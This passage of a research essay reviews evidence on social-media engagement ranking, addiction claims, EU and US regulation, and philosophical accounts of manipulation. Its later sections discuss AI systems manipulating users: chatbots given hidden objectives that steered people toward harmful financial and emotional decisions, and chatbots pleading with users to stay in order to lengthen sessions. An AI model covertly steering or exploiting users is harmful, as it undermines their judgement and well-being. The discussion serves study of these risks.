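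People respond to social rewards. *A Computational Reward Learning Account of Social Media Engagement* (Lindström et al., 2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people and found that they timed their posts as if to maximise their average rate of likes, allowing for the effort of posting. But people also work harder for higher wages, so this finding doesn't show that unpredictability itself has a strong pull. Showing that would require an experiment that gave two groups the same number of likes, one at random and the other on a regular schedule. The unpredictability may also be unintended, since no ranking system can always predict what people will like.

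Some researchers count suspect features instead of measuring their effects. AK Europa, which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes a study that used 55 questions to assess Instagram and TikTok and found at least 40 addiction-promoting elements on each. The count is a useful inventory, but it gives a feature that adds half an hour of daily use the same weight as one that adds none. Companies could remove 30 minor features with little effect.

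### Paying people to leave

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform measure the combined effect of all its features and content. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They paid a random group on each platform $150 to stay off it for the last six weeks of the campaign, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Near the end of the six weeks, they asked participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and combined the answers into one index.

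The longer break improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Either improvement would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In exploratory analysis, the Facebook improvement came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram improvement from women under 25. These patterns need confirming, because comparing many subgroups will produce some differences by chance.

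An earlier experiment found a slightly larger effect. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. Afterwards, when they were free to return, they used Facebook about a fifth less than people who had never left. The month away had apparently weakened their habit. If most of them had been addicted, their use would probably have returned closer to its old level.

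Both results count against the idea that Facebook makes its typical user miserable. They are less informative about addiction, because a small average effect can include large effects on a minority. If 5% of users improved by 1.2 standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average improvement would be 0.06 standard deviations, the same as the Facebook result. People with the worst problems may also have refused to sign up for six weeks without the app. Participants could move to other apps with the same features, so the experiments measured the effect of leaving one platform rather than social media as a whole.

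### The Los Angeles verdict

A court can hold a company responsible for a harmful design without deciding how many of its users are addicted. The trial at which Zuckerberg defended time spent as a proxy for value ended in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health problems. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and by YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

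Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields platforms from responsibility for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The companies objected repeatedly that the case was straying into content. Design and content are hard to separate, because an endless feed of dull posts would not hold anyone's attention for long. If a feature does harm only in combination with attractive posts, a company can argue that the lawsuit is really about the posts.

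Meta replied publicly that the mental health of teenagers is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can tie it to one app. That is a fair warning against blaming Instagram for trends across a generation, but a weaker answer to this verdict, since a substantial factor need not be the only cause. YouTube argued that it is not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The judge refused both companies a new trial in June. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube followed on 13 July. The outcome could affect thousands of similar lawsuits, although a verdict about one woman's history is weak evidence about the average user.

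### The European Commission's cases

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. A regulator can therefore act on a poor risk assessment without proving that any particular person was harmed. The European Commission took this approach to TikTok in February 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could lead to compulsive use, and had disregarded signs such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

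These signs are easier to collect than a diagnosis, but they mostly measure heavy use and habit. In the table above, they might flag the TikTok user while missing someone with the chatbot user's problems. The Commission has a stronger case when it criticises TikTok's screen-time tools as too easy to dismiss, since the time limits that worked in the *Digital Addiction* experiment were harder to get round. The Commission wants TikTok to introduce effective breaks, including at night, change its recommender and phase out infinite scroll. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

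The Commission made similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook on 10 July, adding that Meta's parental controls demand too much time and technical skill from parents (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta can inspect the evidence and reply in writing before any final decision. Some lawyers doubt that the Act supports demands this specific. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and the announcement largely strategic and symbolic.

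In November the Commission found, again provisionally, that the ranking system behind TikTok's "For You" feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. The investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because their concern was repetition. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want to see instead of on signals like viewing time. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate".

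TikTok may have better evidence than the regulators. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case can't show what the feed caused, but comparing the control group with other users could show the average effect of the changes. That would be more persuasive than an outside analysis of videos.

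All three findings are preliminary. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### New laws on design and companionship

The Commission also proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Services would have to let users turn off features that encourage compulsive use, whether the company intended that effect or could reasonably have foreseen it, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, by Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), notes that the draft also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then protect a person's choice to keep scrolling much as it protects a choice to buy. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. The rules would apply only 12 months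 after they enter into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much to users. An off switch for autoplay helps people who plan ahead, but much less if they can turn autoplay back on at midnight with one tap. Turning such features off by default, as the Commission wants Meta to do, avoids part of this problem but is less convenient for people who like them. A delay before autoplay turns back on would more directly help users who change their minds at midnight.

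The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026, would set stricter rules for children. Those aged 13 to 15 could use social media only through accounts tied to a parent's, for up to an hour a day, according to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*. Martin adds that platforms could no longer rely solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that under the proposal chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, which would reduce the risk of emotional dependence, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* ("The EU Kids Act targets overly friendly AI chatbots").

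Some governments have acted separately on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. For users known to be minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break. China's internet regulator proposed broader rules in December 2025. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and required providers to intervene when users showed signs of dependence. It also barred providers from making addiction a design goal.

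The chatbot user in the table spends two hours a day, so would never see a reminder that appears every three hours. An earlier version of California's SB 243 went further, requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.

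## What engagement-ranked feeds do to their users: the experiments

Researchers study how engagement ranking affects people through randomised trials and through audits, which compare the posts that two ranking methods would show to the same person. Both usually compare engagement ranking with a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. A chronological feed is not a neutral sample of what people are saying, because someone who posts forty times a day takes up forty places in it.

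In experiments, ranking by engagement clearly changes what people see, and it affects how they feel while reading. There is less evidence that it changes what they believe, and very little that it changes what they post or share.

### More anger than readers wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking with 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read these tweets in random order. They judged the mood of each one and said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

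The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after reading them (0.27), but also slightly happier (0.12). Milli and colleagues made five predictions, and the only one that failed was that readers would feel happier and less angry. They had expected this because a company that tests whether users return should end up favouring pleasant posts.

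These standard deviations describe variation in the chronological timeline, not differences between people's settled opinions, so they can't be compared with the smaller figures from trials of attitudes. Participants said that the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about the other party (0.17), but they were reacting to a tweet they had just read, and the audit didn't test whether the feeling lasted.

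Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less (0.18). In Twitter's own A/B tests, people spent more time on the service with the algorithm than without it, so at least for politics, the ranking seems to raise use by showing people things they would rather not see.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents were about as common as before. A Democrat who rejects Republican insults and welcomes Democratic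 ones would get a calmer but more one-sided feed.

A small change avoided much of this problem. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers had been breaking ties at random. When they favoured the less hostile tweet instead, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more tweets from their own side. The simulation had only twenty tweets per person, half of them already chosen for engagement. A platform choosing from hundreds could find civil posts from the other side that this pool lacked.

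Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, offer a possible reason why the algorithm gets this wrong. This is the study that compared the values of 715 X users with their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation for posts the algorithm promoted was −0.15. Most of the mismatch was among Democrats (−0.23, against −0.04 for Republicans), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

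People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. Democrats' replies went slightly more to things that conflicted with their values, which fits the idea that replies are a misleading signal for the ranking. But the behaviour data cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those actions were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

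### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders design feeds. In a trial published in *Nature* in 2026, William Brady and his colleagues used this to test three feeds with 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans over the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, one feed imitated the engagement ranking of X and Meta, one was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the reach of accounts that post a lot.

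The engagement feed had roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from Northwestern's business school, puts the post-election rise in political posts at 57.3%, so the 80% may apply mainly to outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If the chronological feed had the same share, a 57% rise would mean about 38 political posts in 100 instead of about 24.

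The engagement feed did not significantly change how often people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the trial interacted with toxic or moralised posts, yet the feed promoted them, which is odd for a system built to predict engagement. Kellogg Insight explains that small groups at the edges of the network do most of the posting and reacting, and the ranking then shows the posts they favour to everyone else. The model by Germano and colleagues assumes something similar, with the keenest users determining what others see at the top. A user can therefore be shown angry posts without ever having engaged with any.

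The feeds also changed what people believed about each other. Users of the engagement feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other party. They thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it really was, perhaps, Brady suggests, because toxic posts tend to arrive with a crowd of people objecting to them. (A quotation in Northwestern University's account has this error running the other way, but the same account calls the direction unexpected, which fits Kellogg's version better.)

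People on the diversified feed saw less toxicity and outrage than people on the engagement feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Northwestern and Kellogg Insight disagree about how the feed worked. According to Northwestern, besides diversifying the feed, the design made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. According to Kellogg Insight, the feed made no judgement about content and only reduced the prominence of the loudest accounts. If Kellogg is right, a platform could reduce hostility considerably without having to judge which posts are hostile.

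Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers built the engagement feed themselves. A company with years of data on each user might build a feed that people enjoy more or find harder to leave.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

Showing people angrier posts does not necessarily change their politics. In the best-known test, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 American election, and published the results in 2023. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

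For a while this looked like strong evidence that feed algorithms have little effect on people's opinions. But Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that the Meta study did not account for them. The criticism mainly concerns the study's findings on misinformation, but the changes also made the ordinary feed slightly different from usual for part of the trial.

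Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. X already let users choose between the two feeds, and 1,206 of these people had been using the chronological feed, while 3,759 had been using the algorithmic one. A random half of each group kept their feed and the rest switched, so the experiment could test the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

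The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
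| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on the first four outcomes, but switching it off had no significant effects. The group for whom it was switched off was three times as large, so a shortage of data does not explain the difference.

The shift to the right was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the political questions. Among those who switched to the algorithm, 25% called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to be sure. People's dislike of the other party (affective polarisation) and their party loyalty did not change.

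The direction of the shift fits what the algorithm promoted. It made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear than in the chronological feed, and liberal posts only 3% more likely. It also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. The experiment covered one platform in 2023, under one owner. An algorithm that favoured left-wing activists might well move people the other way.

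### How a null result and an effect can both be right

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to changes in whom people follow. Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts, none of them run by political activists, and every account posts equally often. She switches to the algorithmic feed, and activists now write a quarter of the posts she sees. She likes some of these posts and follows 15 of the activists. When she returns to the chronological feed, 15 of the 115 accounts she follows belong to activists, so activists write about 13% of the posts she sees, down from 25% but still above the original 0%.

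A trial that recruits her at that point can measure only the smaller change. Her opinions may also have settled by then, so seeing fewer activists would not reverse them. The Meta trial started with people who already used the algorithmic feed, which may be why it found no effect.

X users behaved as this explanation predicts. Among those who started on the chronological feed and let researchers see whom they followed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. At the end of the trial, the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the other group's. Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to the kinds of accounts people followed.

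Trials that pay people to leave a platform cut them off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranked feed. One such trial, in 2018, reduced political polarisation.

Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed are more easily swayed by political posts. They were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for the measured differences, but people who choose an unusual setting may also differ in ways that nobody measured, such as a wish for control. X and Facebook also differ in how political they are. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning new users to either feed from their first day, before they follow anybody, and later switching half of each group to the other feed.

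Audits have the same problem. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter's algorithm had already influenced whom their participants followed, and so what appeared in the chronological timeline. If the algorithm had steered people towards angry accounts, comparing its timeline with the chronological one understates how much anger it adds.

### A slanted version of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 8,883 people used a site built to look like YouTube. The first three experiments tested the "filter bubble", in which a system keeps recommending more of the same. Participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next, up to five videos in all. After each video, one group got two recommendations from each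 side of the debate, while the other got three that agreed with the video they had just seen and one that disagreed.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Their opinions hardly changed. Only a few of the many comparisons found a reliable shift, and those shifts were 0.03 or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

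The null result is informative because the videos themselves could persuade. Moderates got a liberal or a conservative opening video at random, and it changed their opinions by two or three times the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect. But changing the recommendations altered people's viewing very little. With four choices each, a difference of 12 percentage points comes to about half a video per person, which is probably too little to change many minds about gun control.

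The fourth experiment was a stronger test of "rabbit holes", in which each video is more extreme than the last. YouTube's real recommendations led from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones, so the researchers built sequences that grew more extreme and assigned people to watch them. Again they found no substantial effect on attitudes.

Participants in the first three experiments watched for an average of 23 minutes. That is long for a persuasion experiment but short compared with habitual YouTube use, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months of viewing. The experiments also can't show how YouTube's recommendations affected users before 2019, when the company changed them after criticism. The study is good evidence against the claim that one evening of slanted recommendations radicalises ordinary viewers.

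### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment that changed one thing about a feed, whereas replacing a whole feed changes many at once. For ten days in the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users ran a browser extension that could rearrange their "For You" feed. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for partisan violence or opposition to compromise. About one post in ten qualified.

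After three days of normal use, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for some participants, cutting the number they saw by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added more of them, raising the number participants saw by 23%. A week later, the first group rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than its control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the second group rated it 2.5 degrees colder than its own control group did.

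If every hostile post had the same effect, a 91% cut should have had about four times the effect of a 23% increase. The margins of error are wide enough to allow for that, since the true effects could be as small as 0.2 degrees or larger than 4. The trial is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts with about three years of rising partisan hostility in the United States, but a change that appears within a week might fade just as quickly.

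Participants also answered short surveys in the feed about how they felt as they scrolled. Anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when hostile posts moved down and rose by about 5 when they moved up, and sadness changed by about 4 in each direction. These differences did not appear when researchers asked afterwards about emotions during the week. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes them less likely to have given answers they thought the researchers wanted.

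Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects survive for longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension altered what 9,386 adults saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each person got the normal ranking or one of five alternatives:

- **Uprank Bridging** raised posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also lowered insults and moral outrage.
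- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as conservatives taking a typically liberal position.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 news sources, matched to the user's interests.

Taken together, the five versions narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. The effect on a broader index of affective polarisation was only 0.027 standard deviations. Add News (0.044) and the version that lowered toxic posts (0.042) had the clearest effects. There was no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

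One small effect among ten main outcomes could easily be due to chance, but all five rankings had effects in the same direction, and Piccardi's trial had found a similar shift. The result differs from those of earlier trials on Meta's platforms, which reduced reshared posts or demoted like-minded sources and found no effect on polarisation. Those trials changed where posts came from or how they spread, whereas Piccardi and Stray mostly selected posts by their content. This may be why Piccardi and Stray found an effect, though the Meta trials also tested different platforms during a different election.

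The calmer feeds made users a little more tolerant, but users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 standard deviations). This was mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both replaced posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow with posts by strangers.

### Whether a calmer feed loses users

Companies have reason to resist any redesign that reduces use. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and two colleagues found some support for this concern in a trial with 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube in the summer of 2022. For six weeks, their browser extension hid any post or comment that a classifier predicted at least 20% of people would call toxic. One of the researchers describes the trial in ProMarket.

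Participants spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook, and they saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. Across the three platforms, an index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Some of the lost time went to other sites, such as Reddit. People who saw less toxicity also wrote less toxic posts, and feed experiments rarely change what people say. The extension never hid participants' own posts, so this was a change in their behaviour.

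In a follow-up survey of 4,120 people, toxic posts made readers 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts again, and by this measure some of the toxic posts left readers worse off. Toxicity can therefore increase what Kleinberg's model calls moreishness, the pull to keep consuming, without making a feed more valuable to its users.

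Other trials found less of a conflict. Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in visits, time, reposts or likes, though reposts and likes were lower and the trial was too small to detect subtle losses. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The increase on X, which academics produced with a browser extension, suggests that X's own ranking was not the best possible for holding people's attention.

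Differences in method can explain some of the disagreement. Hiding posts reduces the amount people have to read, while reordering them does not. A threshold of two people in ten also includes much ordinary rudeness. On present evidence, Facebook would lose more than X would from a calmer feed.

All these interventions assume that a post's position matters, and Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) isolated its effect in *The Ranking Effect*. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's "popular" page, each with ten posts, and asked them to pick one to three they wanted to read. Different people saw the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of someone choosing it by about 40%. If three in ten people would pick a post at the top, about two in ten would pick it lower down.

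Few participants said position had influenced them. Position did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was, and showing or hiding the numbers of votes and comments made no clear difference either. So ranking can direct people's attention without persuading them that the top post is better. The effect is much weaker than in the illustration of Germano's model. But participants had two minutes, a fixed page and an instruction to choose something, whereas many people on a phone would never scroll as far as the tenth post.

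### What these trials cannot show

The longest of these trials lasted six months, and many people have used ranked feeds for more than a decade. Small effects might build up over that time, or people might get used to angry posts and stop reacting. The date of a trial can matter as much as its length. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would lower engagement on average but raise it in about a third of the months, so two trials run at different times could reach opposite conclusions. Most of the trials described here took place around American elections, when feeds are unusually political.

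Like A/B tests on a small share of users, these trials don't measure how writers would change their posts if everyone's feed were ranked differently. Stray and colleagues expect the benefits to be larger if a platform made that change and politicians and journalists adapted. The researchers also could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so participants got only part of the treatment.

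Experiments of this size are very unlikely to detect rare harms. If recommendations radicalised one viewer in a thousand, that would be about nine of the 8,883 participants in Liu's experiments, too few to noticeably change any average. Among YouTube's more than 2.1 billion monthly users, the same rate would mean about two million people.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns teenagers. Milli, Piccardi, Stray and Chan all studied adults, and the average participant in the X trial was about 50 years old. None of these experiments altered the feed on TikTok, where the European Commission's concerns about young people are most specific. Most were about politics, while the Commission is worried about late-night use, sadness and body image.

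## What counts as manipulation

The feed experiments measured how ranking changed what people saw, felt and believed. They couldn't show whether any of those changes were manipulation, because that depends on how an influence works as well as how strong it is. For example, a documentary may change someone's politics more than a feed does without manipulating them.

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement. Suppose a gym wants Ana to renew her membership. It could persuade her by showing how often she came last year and what each visit cost. It could coerce her by threatening to publish her medical form, which would leave her only one bearable option. It could deceive her by falsely saying that the price goes up tomorrow. It could attract her by building a pool. It could also ask her favourite trainer to tell her how hurt he will be if she leaves, which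 most people would call manipulation.

Manipulation has no sharp boundaries. Deception is usually a form of it, but a manipulator can also tell only the truth, for instance by describing recent plane crashes to someone he wants to keep off a flight. Making oneself attractive often works on other people's feelings and still seems innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which shows little of how a person looks on an ordinary day.

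### Three philosophical accounts

One account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine, but the definition leaves out guilt trips, which are standard examples of manipulation. A mother who says "after all I've done for you" doesn't bypass her son's reason, because she gives him something to think about. Widening the definition to cover every appeal to emotion would include guilt trips, but also the photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets.

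In *Online Manipulation* (2018), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as "hidden influence", which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. This account is popular in research on AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone is a counterexample to this account, because they know exactly what he is doing and why, and he may wear them down anyway.

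The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for such states. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in both ways, by giving him a false belief about his wife and a jealousy that nothing justifies. Peer pressure is harder to fit into this account. If a boy's friends say they will drop him unless he smokes, and they mean it, his belief that they will is true and his worry about losing them is reasonable.

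Noggle's 2025 revision tries to include such cases. It treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and one kind of mistake is acting against one's own better judgement. On this view, people in Kleinberg's two-selves model make a mistake when they watch videos they don't want to watch. A company that made its videos harder to stop watching to sell those extra minutes would be manipulating people, even if every video was honest. But the boy who smokes may have decided, perhaps correctly, that his friends matter more to him than one cigarette. If so, he has given in to pressure without acting against his own judgement.

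Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a weakness or being hard to see through, and the more of them an influence has, the more clearly it is manipulation.

### Four conditions for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar approach to software. It discusses four conditions that a definition might use (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) without settling on one combination.

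A system has an **incentive** to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training. To test for this, researchers can draw a diagram of what the system chooses, what those choices affect and what earns reward. If a path runs from the choice of posts through the user's anger to replies, and replies earn reward, the system has an incentive to make the user angry. It may still not do so, perhaps because it has too little data to learn that anger leads to replies. Planning further ahead adds incentives, since getting a user hooked takes more than one step, and a system that plans over months might even gain by changing what the user wants. The diagram can also miss manipulation, because a chatbot may pick up manipulative language from novels and web pages without being rewarded for using it.

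**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. This is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, without claiming that the system has a mind. They also discuss a definition by their co-author Henry Ashton, which requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Foresight is hard to establish in a language model because its picture of the world can't be inspected.

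A more practical test, which builds on work by Kenton and colleagues, is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Researchers could retrain a chatbot in a setting where pleading with users to stay no longer lengthens conversations. If the chatbot stops pleading, it was probably doing so to prolong conversations. If it continues, it may only be imitating how people say goodbye. The test works even when nobody has declared what the system is for.

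**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable, because they may not know, or may agree with whatever the question suggests. An experiment can help. In Chan's Reddit study, a post's position influenced people's choices, though few of them thought it had. But this also shows that the condition is easy to meet, since a newspaper's layout probably influences readers in much the same way. Carroll and colleagues found no general answer to what users must be unaware of for influence to be covert. It could be how the system decides, how its developers trained it, or that it exists.

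**Harm.** On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. It is hard to choose what to compare the action with. The feed trials mostly used a chronological feed, but the comparison could also be a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed. Comparing users with their earlier selves doesn't work, because people change anyway, and a news feed that taught them something would count as harming them.

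Harm probably doesn't belong in the definition of manipulation. If a man tricks a friend out of going back to an abusive partner, he has probably helped her, but he has still manipulated her. Harm matters more for deciding which manipulation to prevent.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that people who know about an influence and accept it are being persuaded, while those who know and don't accept it are being coerced. The second claim seems wrong. The son in the guilt trip sees what his mother is doing and resents it, but he could stay at home. Under the definition the paper cites, coercion means reducing someone's acceptable options to one, and his mother hasn't done that.

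### Manipulation that nobody intended

Suppose an engineer tests twenty versions of a notification and ships the one that brings the most people back. That version makes people feel guilty, although nobody wrote it to do that and nobody asked why it performed best.

If manipulation requires a human intention, the notification is not manipulative, and a company could avoid the charge by never looking at why its tests succeed, which is hard to accept. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even among people, wanting a result and being reckless about how one gets it is enough for manipulation. Michael Klenk's account fits the notification even better. He holds that manipulators disregard whether their influence shows people any reason to do what the manipulators want. A test that counts only return visits is designed without any measure of whether the notification gave people a reason to return.

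Others look for the intention outside the software. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring it from the designer's or user's aims, or from the product's purpose. It also suggests replacing the test of intention with one of foreseeable harm, as the law of negligence does. The argument from foreseeability gets stronger with repeated testing, because a company that may not have expected appeals to guilt to perform best in its first test can hardly say the same after its tenth.

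There is also some evidence that a system can find manipulative methods by itself. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Sabour and colleagues gave chatbots hidden objectives, and the chatbots could steer users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. This was not wholly unintended, because people had supplied the objectives, but a company also supplies the objective when it tells a system to maximise the time users spend on it.

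### Four hard cases

The table applies each account to four cases. A feed shows you posts that provoke outrage because they keep you scrolling. A language app sends reminders that make you feel guilty, which you signed up for. A friend says "don't go yet" as you put on your coat. A chatbot writes the same words when you say goodbye, because they lengthen sessions. Researchers have run experiments on chatbot farewells like this one.

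| Account or condition | Outrage feed | Language app | Friend | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
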